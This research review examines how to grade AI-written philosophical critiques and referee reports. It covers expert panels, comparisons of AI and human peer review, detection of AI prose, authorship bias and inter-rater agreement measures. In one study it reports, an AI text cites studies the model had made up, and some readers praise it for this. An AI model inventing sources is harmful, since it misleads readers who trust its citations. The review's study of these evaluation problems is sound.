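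The experts agreed more about which critiques were best than about exact scores. The team used a second loss that depends only on how a rater orders critiques of the same position, with bigger penalties for reversing a pair that the experts consider far apart. On this measure, the experts' initial ratings scored between 0.007 and 0.024 against the final average, and GPT-5 scored 0.068. An expert who reversed every pair of critiques 0.3 apart would score 0.3 on those pairs, so the experts evidently got most of the important comparisons right. The sample is too small to say much about GPT-5, whose margin of error is as large as its score.

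The team reports that the raters resolved the vast majority of their large disagreements. But it counts a disagreement as resolved when no two raters are more than 0.3 apart, so one rater could still give a critique 0.4 and another 0.7. That is a modest standard for people who have spent a working day on 52 critiques. Even with only four raters present, the meetings would have taken about 30 hours of expert time, and few other projects could hold such meetings for a thousand texts.

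### Why the experts disagreed

When the raters disagreed, it was most often because they had understood the same words differently. One position, for example, is a blog post by Oesterheld on beliefs about who, where or when one is. The raters debated whether its conclusion is only that such beliefs still matter to a pragmatist, who cares about a belief only if it makes a difference to action, or also that people should be pragmatists. An attack on pragmatism is a much stronger objection to the post if the post recommends pragmatism. The text remained ambiguous to the panel even though Oesterheld was one of the raters.

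Vague critiques cause the same trouble. A model's critique of approval voting, in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like, opened with a correct point but followed it with an example so wrong that it made the critique harder to understand. The raters disagreed about how much credit the opening deserved. A generous grader fills in the good argument that the critique seems to be making, while a strict one scores only what is written. The team says that models sometimes make a correct point "by accident" and then show in the next sentence that they have not understood it. It suggests using positions that call for longer, more detailed critiques in future, because graders are less likely to read a sophisticated argument into a few careless lines if the argument takes a page to state.

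The housing critique raised a different question: whether proponents of the position had already considered the objection. Anyone who proposes to relocate families by force presumably knows that people like to choose where they live, and if so, they would learn nothing new from the critique. But they may have badly underestimated how much people value that choice, which would make the critique a serious one. The four raters gave it overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

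This was one of three large disagreements that remained after the discussion. Another concerned the earlier case of whether a person born without legs is unfree to walk, about which the raters had different intuitions. In the third, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

Raters also disagreed about how much detail a critique needs before it refutes a position, and sometimes about whether a line of argument was right. Large gaps in the correctness scores usually arose because raters had guessed at the proportion of true statements in a critique instead of counting them, and they fixed this easily. In the middle of the scale, between about 0.2 and 0.8, two raters could differ by up to 0.3 on a critique's strength and find no particular reason for it. Near the ends of the scale, even a small difference, such as between 0.01 and 0.1, usually had an explanation.

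In their general account of their discussions, LMCA's raters said that misreadings and ambiguities caused more trouble than philosophical differences, but they didn't count cases. Their account is encouraging for the team's premise, because clearer texts can reduce misreadings and ambiguities. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did count the causes of disagreement, among AI safety researchers comparing research proposals, by recording their discussions and using an AI model to sort the disagreements. One person had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, both found the text confusing in 6%, and in 5% it was unclear how well the proposal answered the question it was meant for. Different expectations about how experiments would turn out caused 23%, and different views of what makes a proposal valuable caused 21%. Judging a research proposal involves more guesswork about the future than judging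 a critique does, so LMCA's raters may well be right about their own case. Still, experts who disagree for deep reasons can easily start by accusing each other of misreading.

### Correcting mistakes or giving in

Graders can converge for good or bad reasons, and you can't tell which from their scores. Suppose one grader gives a critique 0.2 while three others give it 0.7, and after an hour's discussion the first moves to 0.6. The others may have pointed out a sentence the first grader had overlooked, or the first grader may have grown tired of being the only one who disagreed.

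The team tried to prevent the second outcome by telling raters to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed. The dataset also keeps the ratings from before and after each discussion, so anyone with access can see which raters changed their scores and by how much. These precautions are sensible, but the instruction is hard to follow because people who feel outnumbered will often find the majority's reasons more convincing.

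Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked nearly all of her ratings for the 52 critiques without seeing any other person's. She had access to the best AI graders' ratings but felt they helped much less than checking again. Her average distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. No colleague could have pressured her into those changes, so careful rereading seems to have removed many errors. But the final average was settled later, in meetings with Cooper, who knew the dataset better than anyone. If the others tended to defer to her, the average would have moved towards her revised ratings, which could also explain the drop.

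Baig and colleagues designed their study of research proposals so that each expert could be compared with experts who took no part in the same discussion. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then split into two pairs that held separate discussions. If discussion corrects mistakes, researchers should agree more often with members of the other pair afterwards. There is no reason to expect this if the two people in a pair merely give in to each other.

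Researchers agreed with the other pair about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% of the time after it, when chance would give 50%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion, where it was 68%. For judgments made with strong confidence before discussion, it was 59%. Discussion may have helped researchers work out which of their opinions were well founded, but the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, and the researchers were not confident about the same proposals before and after.

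This result doesn't transfer directly to LMCA. The proposals all came from one AI system, often in answer to the same question, and may have been so similar in quality that raters had little basis for agreeing on which were better. LMCA's raters also agreed much more to begin with. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement within a group as proof that the group has improved. Everyone who rated the 52 critiques also discussed them, so LMCA has no outside raters for comparison. Splitting the six raters into two separate discussion groups of three would have allowed that comparison without adding raters.

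### How much the ratings can show

The six raters were unusually likely to agree because they are close collaborators who developed the rubric and had discussed many examples together. Cooper and Oesterheld research conceptual questions, and Oesterheld has published on decision theory. Philosophers from different departments who had never discussed with each other what a score of 0.5 means would probably disagree more at first and might not converge as readily. Nobody has tested whether specialists in areas such as Kant or feminist philosophy would give these critiques similar scores.

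The agreement test also provides less evidence than 52 independent critiques would, because its 52 critiques concern only 19 positions, and a rater who misunderstands a position is likely to misjudge every critique of it. The raters also worked under different conditions. Cooper had rated many of the critiques under earlier versions of the rubric and did not know which ones were in the test. The other raters usually knew, and may have taken extra care.

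Critiques by models were disproportionately weak. In the test set of *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), a follow-up by the LMCA project, Cooper and the other experts gave 100 critiques a score of 0.1 or less, and models had written 58 of them. This doesn't show that AI is worse than people at philosophical objections, because AI graders helped choose the AI critiques, and the weak ones that got in tended to be those that a model would overrate. Qwen, an open model, for example, gave those 58 critiques an average of 0.72 and the 42 equally poor human ones 0.62. The follow-up describes this selection effect as fairly weak and suggests that Qwen may also have been responding to a fluent, confident style.

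The human critiques are no better as a standard of comparison, because some come from student debaters speaking under time limits and others from researchers writing at leisure. It also isn't clear that the raters never knew who had written a critique. They hid their scores from one another, but that doesn't hide authorship, and their remark about models being right by accident suggests that they sometimes knew or guessed that a critique was AI-written. A grader who suspects that an AI didn't understand its own point may give it less credit than they would give a person for the same words.

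Many of the AI critiques also came from models that are now old. Cooper and colleagues describe a way to test new ones. A model writes a new critique of a position that already has three rated critiques, and a second model scores it after reading the rubric and those three examples. Cooper and colleagues find these scores fairly accurate, but the scores come from an AI grader rather than an expert. The dataset is not public, as the research group Epoch AI notes, so an outside panel would have to ask Redwood Research for access before it could check the experts' scores or add its own.

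## Can AI referee reports be graded in the same way?

A critique in LMCA usually raises one objection to a single position. A referee report covers a whole paper and normally has four parts: a summary, criticisms, a judgment of how important the paper is, and a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. A referee who summarizes a paper well can still misjudge its importance, so each part needs its own test.

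The summary is the easiest part of a referee report to check, because anyone who has read the paper carefully can do it. A criticism needs two checks, one for whether the fault exists and one for how much it matters. Judging how much it matters requires knowing the field, and experts often disagree. Researchers can compare the report's recommendation with the decision the paper eventually received, though human referees also often disagree about what the decision should be.

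*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) makes this last comparison for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference where some of the reviews were AI-generated. Among papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected paper about 80% of the time, and a higher average AI score about 75% of the time. But the people making the decisions had presumably read these reviews. If they gave less weight to reviews that sounded like AI, the human scores would predict the decisions better even if the AI scores were just as sound.

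### Counting shared criticisms

Researchers grade AI referee reports in three main ways. They count how many of the human referees' criticisms the AI also made, ask experts or the paper's authors to score the report's quality (preferably blind), or have a specialist check whether each criticism is correct.

Counting matches is easy, since a language model can do the matching, but it penalizes an AI system for noticing something new. Suppose a paper argues that promises made under threat are still binding. Ana, a referee, makes four criticisms, one of which is that the paper uses "consent" in two senses. Ben, another referee, also makes four, but only his point about "consent" matches any of hers. An AI system makes three. It notices the problem with "consent", points out that a premise in section 2 contradicts the conclusion of section 4, and complains that the paper never defines "threat".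 The contradiction is real, and both humans missed it. The complaint is false, because the paper defines "threat" on page 3.

Neither of those last two criticisms matches anything Ana or Ben wrote, so the AI's best criticism and its worst one count the same in an overlap score. The AI also found only one of Ana's four criticisms, or 25%. But Ben also found only one, and this doesn't show that he is a bad referee. The AI's overlap with Ana should therefore be compared with Ben's overlap with her, not with 100%.

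Real referees are a lot like Ana and Ben. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews of the same manuscripts by three AI models. On average, a second human referee made about 26% of the first one's criticisms. An AI model made about 27%, with about half as many criticisms per review. Roughly a quarter of the AI criticisms matched none from the human referees, so an overlap test would have counted them all as failures. Yet specialists judged 82% of them correct, compared with 84% of the matched ones. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant.

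The AI models' criticisms overlapped much more than the human reviewers' did. If one criticism is picked from each of two reviews of the same paper, the chance that both make the same point is about 3% for two humans and 21% for two AI models. A journal that replaced three human referees with three AI ones would therefore get a lot of repetition.

### The Unjournal comparison

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and other social sciences. It publishes the evaluations but does not accept or reject papers. Usually two experts each write something like a referee report and rate the paper on seven criteria. Each rating is a percentile that compares the paper with other serious research in its area from the last three years.

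Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, gave GPT-5 Pro the same papers and the same rubric. The model worked from a single prompt, could not look anything up, and had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any scores. Forty-five papers had ratings from both the model and humans.

The team measured agreement mainly with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Two human evaluators' ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's ratings correlated at 0.52 with the human average, but an average of two people's ratings is less noisy than one person's and therefore easier to match. Correcting for this lowers the model's figure to 0.44, almost the same as the human one. The sample is small, and the margin of error on the human figure runs from 0.13 to 0.66,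 so GPT-5 Pro could be noticeably better or worse than a second expert.

The model did worse than the humans on another measure, ordinary correlation, which takes account of the distances between scores as well as their order. It was 0.57 between two humans and only 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the human average. This may be because GPT-5 Pro typically gave scores closer to the middle when the experts rated a paper very highly or very harshly. Scoring a few terrible papers too high hardly changes the ranking, but it lowers an ordinary correlation a lot. An editor would care about those papers too, since a referee that doesn't mark down bad work is not much help.

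GPT-5 Pro also gave higher ratings overall, averaging 80.6 against the experts' 74.2. But *Appendix A — Results*, an online supplement to the comparison, gives figures for several other models, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 7.6 points below the humans.

The experts agreed much less about questions that bear on importance than about overall quality. Their ratings of how far a paper advanced knowledge correlated at 0.18, and their ratings of its relevance to global priorities at 0.13. If a model disagrees with one expert about importance, that is little evidence that the model is wrong, because another expert would probably disagree with the first too.

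To see which criticisms the AI missed, the team asked a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, to list and rank the main problems in each of 14 papers. They then compared its lists with the human evaluators' main concerns. The model raised nearly all of those concerns on some papers but missed key ones on others. GPT-5.2 Pro also graded its own output by deciding which problems matched, and the team had not finished checking its decisions by hand.

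The human list was incomplete too, because Unjournal managers had compiled it from the concerns they considered most important. As the team explains in another online supplement, *Results*, an evaluator may still have made an AI criticism that has no match on the list. The AI's contradiction in the example about promises would have failed this test as well.

### Checking each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by having 45 scientists from the same subfields as the papers judge the human and AI criticisms directly, which took 469 hours. The scientists decided whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, then whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

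| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human referee, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009), while the other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best human. The scientists rated GPT-5.2's review as a whole at least as good as the best human's in 49% of cases.

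The percentages in the last column probably favour the AI. Each model could make at most five criticisms and had to choose the most significant ones. The human referees had no limit, and a referee who adds a list of typos lowers their percentage without making the report worse. The best human referees made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, while GPT-5.2 made 259. These totals count some papers twice because two scientists rated them.

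The study also wasn't fully blind. The scientists had to know which reviews came from AI in order to say which of those matched the best human one. They could have told from the format anyway, because every AI criticism consisted of a claim followed by quotations and comments, while the humans wrote ordinary prose.

The scientists commonly complained of two failings. In 37 comments, they said a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, although the paper included an equation that did so. In another 54, they said a model lacked knowledge of what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. A specialist replied that CERN keeps such details internal and nobody expects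 authors to release them.

A philosopher could easily check for the first failing by finding the page where the paper answers the objection. The second would be harder to judge in philosophy. Suppose an AI referee complains that a paper on moral knowledge never argues that there are moral facts. Many specialists would call this unreasonable, because a paper has to take some things for granted. But a philosopher who doubts that there are moral facts might think it an excellent point. Scoring such a criticism raises the same difficulties as scoring a single objection in LMCA.

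### Scoring whole reports

Scoring a whole report is quicker, but few of the recent studies were blind. Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, had an experienced editor score 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five papers submitted to the medical journal *BMJ*. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 out of 5 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, and the human reviews averaged 2.70. These results are preliminary, and the team plans to cover 200 submissions and add a second editor. The published abstract does not mention hiding who wrote the reviews.

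In a much larger trial, the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of its 22,977 main-track papers one AI review. Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). However, 49% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% disagreed. The conference had clearly labelled the AI reviews (*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, 2026), so the ratings reflect people's attitudes to AI as well as the quality of the reviews. Authors also have a stake when they rate reviews of their own papers.

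*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system gave human reviewers feedback on their reviews, and 27% of those who received it made revisions. Blinded graders found the revised reviews more informative. They were assessing human reviews rather than AI-written ones, so the study is evidence that AI can help a human referee but doesn't show that it can replace one.

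Kim, Deng and colleagues' study points to a new problem in comparing human and AI reports. The organizers of ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, banned some reviewers from using language models at all, but 22.5% of them admitted in an anonymous survey afterwards to using one. A team that collects new "human" reports can therefore no longer assume that people wrote them unaided.

### AI referees in philosophy

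In philosophy, the evidence about AI referee reports is mostly suspicion and anecdote. The doctoral student who wrote to Daily Nous about two conflicting reports suspected that the more positive one was AI-generated. Detection software also flagged it, though the student knew that such software is unreliable. In the comments, the philosopher Daniel Weltman said he was 95% sure he had received one AI-generated report.

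Weinberg's objections to the practice are mostly about honesty and confidentiality. An editor asks a particular person for a judgment, so a referee who secretly uses an AI system is passing off its work as their own, much as if they had given the job to a graduate student. The author may not have agreed to have the manuscript uploaded, and some publishers forbid uploading it. The student added that an author who wanted a model's opinion could ask for one without waiting months for a journal to send it. These objections would apply even if AI reports were excellent.

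Others argued about quality. A commenter called R.R. Urmason claimed that referees should use the most reliable way to find errors that the journal allows, and that this sometimes includes AI. Brian Weatherson replied that permitting AI might improve some reports and still lower the average quality, because referees who meant only to double-check their work would end up letting the model write their reports.

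The trial at ICML 2026 offers some evidence on Weatherson's worry, though from another field. The organizers randomly assigned some reviewers either to the ban or to a policy that let them use AI to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the papers. Of the surveyed reviewers under the looser policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use. Even so, the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, rated reviews under that policy higher than those under the ban, though by just 0.08 on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5. If everyone under the ban had obeyed it, the difference might have been larger, in favor of either policy.

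One commenter on Daily Nous tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a rough philosophy draft of about 5,000 words, already knowing that the draft ignored a major literature. The model missed this, raised a couple of trivial worries, one based on a misunderstanding, and called the paper publishable after minor revisions. It also missed that one inference depended on a questionable assumption, which the commenter learned only after showing the paper to a colleague. Kenny Easwaran, one of the judges of the AI Philosophy Competition, also had poor results with a few papers. Urmason replied that models do better with narrow tasks, such as checking whether an argument is valid, but gave no examples, and Weltman asked for some.

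Nobody appears to have published a blind comparison of human and AI referee reports on philosophy papers, though a small one could have escaped notice. Most journals keep their referee reports private, so a team running a comparison would probably have to commission the human reports, as the Unjournal does. It would need at least two human reports on each paper to measure how much they overlap. It would also have to give people and models the same limit on the number of criticisms and put all the reports in the same format. The paper's author could then check each report's summary of the paper, while specialists who hadn't refereed it scored the criticisms one by one.

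## Can graders be kept from recognizing AI writing?

Graders may still recognize who wrote a text after the author's name is removed. LMCA's raters score each critique without seeing its source, but Cooper and colleagues say it is often obvious when a language model wrote one. Raters could see the source of some early critiques, but the team later hid it because they thought it might influence the scores.

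A rater who recognized the style of a critique could make a fair guess at its score before thinking about the argument. Model-written critiques in LMCA tend to be weak, while the long ones the team wrote, which have a distinct style, are almost always strong. The raters may also have recognized their colleagues' work, or their own.

### Who recognizes AI prose

Most people are bad at recognizing AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. In the studies of essays, academic manuscripts and application statements, readers were right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Twenty experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons were right only 54% of the time on full-length manuscripts in their field. But two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy program identified AI-generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

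Practice with AI seems to matter more than expertise in the subject. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested readers on 300 nonfiction articles, half of them AI-generated. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. The vote remained accurate even when the researchers had a model paraphrase its text or write more like a human, although one of the five missed every article written in the more human style. These readers looked for words that models overuse, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. Four people with little or no experience of using AI to write did little better than guessing, but were almost as confident as the experienced readers. Short training doesn't seem to make up for inexperience, since *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports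 that readers' accuracy after training was about 55%.

There is little evidence for philosophy apart from the Dennett experiment, which used a model that is now very old. In *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (Daily Nous), a philosophy professor describes being completely convinced, after about 20 minutes with a submission, that AI had written most or all of it. The journal's editor was not convinced, and it is unclear who was right. Such suspicions are often well founded, at least in machine learning. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that, of 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that authors had called AI-written, detection software classed 86% as fully AI-generated and 3% as fully human. But authors presumably reported only the most obvious cases, so these figures don't show how many AI-written reviews they missed.

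AI graders are probably harder to blind than human graders. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether a model could identify both who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas from a single document. The best current models got both right 91% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-4o in 2024.

### What suspicion does to a score

A grader who suspects that an AI wrote an essay might give it less benefit of the doubt and mark it down, or might mark it up because it beats low expectations. For example, a philosopher who expects empty prose from an AI might give a competent essay an 8, but give the same essay a 6 if they thought a doctoral student had written it.

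*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found clear evidence that readers mark writing down when they believe an AI wrote it. In the study, 556 people saw pairs of short passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose which better matched a given literary style. Without labels, they chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% with swapped labels. The labels had a much larger effect on thirteen language models doing the same task, which chose the AI passage 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. Evaluators also praised a feature under one label and criticized it under the other.

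By contrast, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of the author's name on ratings. Its 254 participants each read one of two very short AI-written stories, with a human author's name, an AI's name or no name. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human name and 4.52 with the AI's, a gap that chance could easily explain. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story if it had the AI's name on it, but readers who liked AI were not, so a small average effect can hide larger ones among some readers. The study was also too small to rule out a modest penalty for the AI's name.

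Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to philosophical argument than literary style is. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, they asked people to score the logical reasoning in two unlabelled texts on one topic. About nine in ten recognized which text was AI-generated, and people with a lower opinion of AI's reasoning tended to give that text lower scores. Cun and colleagues call this bias, but people who found the AI text badly argued might have thought less of AI as a result. Some participants praised the AI text for citing studies that the model had made up.

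There is less evidence that graders give AI writing higher marks because it exceeds their low expectations. Such a bias might help explain why the scholars in Meng and colleagues' study scored GPT-4.5 above the professors while denying that it could do philosophy. Or the scholars may have thought its answers were better.

### Why more essays don't help

Suppose that human and AI essays are equally good, and that graders take a full mark off any essay they suspect of being AI-written. The gap in average marks then equals the difference between the shares of AI and human essays they suspect. In a test with ordinary GPT-4o articles, Russell and colleagues' frequent AI users suspected 93% of the AI texts and 4% of the human ones, so graders like them would put the AI essays 0.89 marks behind. The inexperienced readers suspected 57% of the AI texts and 52% of the human ones. Graders like them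 would unfairly mark down many essays in both groups, but the gap would be only 0.05 marks.

A team could reduce the bias by recruiting philosophers who rarely use AI. But this would make the panel harder to fill, and people who avoid AI may have unusually strong feelings about it.

Grading more essays reduces the effect of chance, but not the bias from graders' suspicions. Suppose the AI and human essays are equally good, but suspicion lowers the AI essays' scores by half a mark on average. Suppose also that scores within each group have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of one mark. With 20 essays of each kind, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.6 marks, so the team would probably report no clear difference. With 2,000 of each, the margin is about 0.06, and the team would confidently but wrongly report that the AI essays are half a mark worse. If graders instead marked the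 AI essays up, a bigger sample would make the team equally confident that AI was better. The two errors could cancel out if some graders made one and some the other, but the team couldn't count on their being the same size.

### Rewriting every text in one style

One remedy is to have a model rewrite all the essays, both human and AI, in the same plain style. AI-sounding prose would then no longer help graders identify the AI essays. But rewriting can damage an argument.

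Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student argued that the cars' benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to fix only the grammar, reversed the premise to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. A philosophy grader would penalize the student for a bad inference that the model introduced. All three models were small and cheap, and a better one would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

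Rewriting can also repair an argument. A model that clarified one of LMCA's vague critiques would have to choose between the critique's possible meanings. If it chose one that made a good point, the grader would credit the author for the model's interpretation.

Checking the rewrites takes expert time and may not settle whether their meaning has changed. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators compared claims with rewritten versions meant to keep their meaning. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. Philosophers would probably find a whole essay harder to check than a single claim.

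Even a perfect rewrite leaves the ideas unchanged. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified 97% of the time whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, so an AI grader could often tell that the ideas came from an AI even after a rewrite. It is unclear whether philosophers could do the same.

Rewriting can also test whether a grader relies on style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes such a test of Qwen, a model the LMCA project had trained on its experts' scores. Before training, Qwen gave 29% of the weakest AI critiques a score of at least 0.9, but only 10% of equally weak human ones. After training, it gave none of them a score that high. It could have done this just by learning to give lower scores to prose that sounds like AI.

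The project's researchers therefore had the trained and untrained models score rewritten critiques and Mandarin translations. The trained model kept its advantage on the rewrites, so memorized wording can't explain the improvement. The Mandarin results were less clear. The trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of five runs, though longer training helped a lot in the one run where the researchers tried it. They warn that some superficial cues could survive a paraphrase. A habit of raising three brief objections, for example, would also survive translation.

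A team could test its human graders in the same way by giving half the panel the original essays and the other half the rewrites. If the gap between the grades for human and AI essays differed between the two halves, the team would have to read the essays to find out whether the graders had been responding to style or the rewriting had changed the arguments.

### Decoys, guesses and false labels

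A team could make recognizing AI prose less useful to graders without changing the prose. If all the human essays come from professors and the AI essays are mostly poor, graders will soon learn to expect little from anything that sounds like AI. Adding weak human essays and strong AI ones would break this link between style and quality. So would adding essays in which a philosopher supplied the argument and a model wrote the prose. But adding 20 essays to a set of 40 would increase the grading by half, and it won't change the opinions of AI that graders already held.

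Asking graders to guess who wrote each essay takes almost no effort and shows how far the blinding failed, which is worth reporting in any study. The question is best left until all the scores are in, because asking earlier would put graders on the alert. In one small experiment that Ramos reviewed, people who knew they might be talking to a chatbot correctly judged whether they were 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who didn't know.

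Comparing the scores of essays that graders took for human with those they took for AI may not show whether suspicion lowers scores, because graders may base their guesses on quality. *LLM or Human?* (2026) makes a similar comparison using readers' guesses about research summaries and their ratings. *The Perfection Paradox* (2026) reports that 13 of 16 experts thought a person had designed an AI-generated software interface, often because it was so consistent and thorough. If graders assume that bad essays come from machines, the essays they take for AI will have lower scores even if suspicion has no effect on their grading.

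False labels avoid this problem because the team decides at random what each grader believes. Haverals and Martin's swapped labels are a good example to follow. Some philosophers would be told that a colleague wrote an essay and others that an AI wrote it, and the difference in their scores would measure the effect of the belief. The team could then allow for this effect when comparing human and AI essays.

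This is the best way to measure the bias, but it requires several graders for every essay under each label. The team also has to deceive experts and tell them so afterwards, which may make them reluctant to volunteer again. Graders must also notice the labels and believe them. In Todasco and Cesare's study, 14% of participants could not correctly say who the story's author was supposed to be, although they had seen the label just before reading. A philosopher who recognizes AI prose may not believe that a colleague wrote it, and the experiment would then underestimate the bias.

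### Should graders know the author?

All these remedies make sense only if graders should ignore who wrote a text. Schwitzgebel argues that ignoring authorship throws away evidence. Daily Nous quotes him as saying that experts choose words with sensitivities they may not be aware of, and that approving a model's sentence is much more passive than writing one. He also thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions.

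The philosopher Dale Miller replied that knowing the author helps readers choose among unpublished papers online, but matters much less once a paper has appeared in a journal like *Ethics*. Another commenter objected that quality varies widely even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any referee. Miller agreed that a respected philosopher's name would still matter somewhat, but doubted that an unknown human's would matter much. Eli Alshanetsky accepted Schwitzgebel's point about word choice but not a rule based on it. He argued that editors would have to rely on pledges and hunches, since nobody can verify that a person wrote a paper, and that peer review would become less anonymous.

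Some editors and referees say that only the argument should count. Daniel Greco is uncomfortable rejecting an otherwise publishable paper because AI wrote it. He compares such a paper to a mathematical proof, which helps readers understand something no matter who produced it. Graham Harman says that the papers he suspects have faults that would get a human's paper rejected too. In one, at least half the sentences were little more than lists. As an editor, Kenny Easwaran has suspected about a dozen submissions of being AI-written and found only one promising enough to send to a referee. But both are describing papers that aroused their suspicion, and a good AI-written paper might not have done so. Daily Nous advises referees who suspect illicit AI use to stop and write to the editor, partly because the suspicion could unfairly lower their opinion of the paper.

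Schwitzgebel's view suits a reader deciding what to read or how far to trust it, while the editors' view suits anyone measuring the quality of the work. Suppose a reader has found that essays by human experts usually deserve a 7 and AI essays a 5, and a quick look at a new essay suggests an 8. A reader who weighs experience and first impression equally would give it 7.5 if a human expert wrote it and 6.5 if an AI did. That is a sensible way to decide whether to keep reading, but in a comparison of human and AI philosophy it would give the humans a one-mark lead for identical work, based entirely on the expectation that the comparison was meant to test.

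## How much do expert graders agree with one another?

Blind grading may stop graders from marking an essay down because AI wrote it, but they can still disagree about how good the essay is. Few researchers have measured how closely professional philosophers agree when they grade. LMCA is an exception, but its experts are close colleagues, and it measures their disagreement with its own loss function, which makes the results hard to compare with figures from other fields. Most of the evidence on agreement between graders comes from French school exams and from peer review in the sciences.

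### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even if the graders choose at random. Suppose two philosophers each decide whether 100 critiques succeed, each accepts 20, and they agree about 74. If they had chosen their 20 at random, they would be expected to both accept 4% of the critiques (0.2 × 0.2) and both reject 64% (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% agreement by chance.

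Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two philosophers, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means that two graders always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance, so the philosophers' agreement is less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. In a more extreme example from The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, two raters who each pick one of six journal tiers at random will agree one time in six, even though their ratings contain no information.

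Kappa works well for verdicts such as "accept" and "reject" but badly for marks. On a scale from 0 to 20, ordinary kappa treats marks of 12 and 13 as being as serious a disagreement as marks of 3 and 16. Weighted versions count smaller differences as partial agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. It also works with any number of graders and with missing scores, so it suits a panel in which each philosopher reads only some of the essays.

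For marks on a scale, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation. It estimates inter-rater reliability by splitting the variance of the marks, a measure of how spread out they are, into three parts:

intraclass correlation = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between graders + leftover variance)

The variance between graders comes from some being harsher overall than others. The remaining variance comes from graders' reactions to particular texts and from chance. If every grader reads every text and only the ranking matters, researchers often leave out the variance between graders. An ordinary correlation also ignores it, so Ruth's and Omar's marks for essays A, B and C have a perfect correlation of 1 even though Omar's are always two marks lower.

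### Sixty-six teachers and six scripts

The calculation can be illustrated with real marks from *La loterie des notes au bac* (Suchaut, 2008), a study of 66 French teachers of economics and social science, 34 in one region and 32 in another. The teachers in each region all marked the same three scripts from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam, on its scale from 0 to 20. They didn't know the scripts' original exam marks.

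The teachers gave the same script very different marks. One script received marks ranging from 5 to 16. Another got a 4 from a teacher who complained that the pupil had not mastered all the concepts, and a 14 from a teacher who praised the pupil's command of the material.

For the first region, Suchaut's analysis gives a mean square of 189.9 between scripts, 5.0 between markers and 7.4 for the leftover variation. A mean square is an intermediate figure that still mixes real differences with noise. Subtracting the leftover figure from the one for scripts and dividing by the 34 markers gives a variance between scripts of (189.9 − 7.4) / 34 = 5.4. The same calculation for the markers, dividing by the three scripts, gives (5.0 − 7.4) / 3, which counts as zero because a real variance can't be negative.

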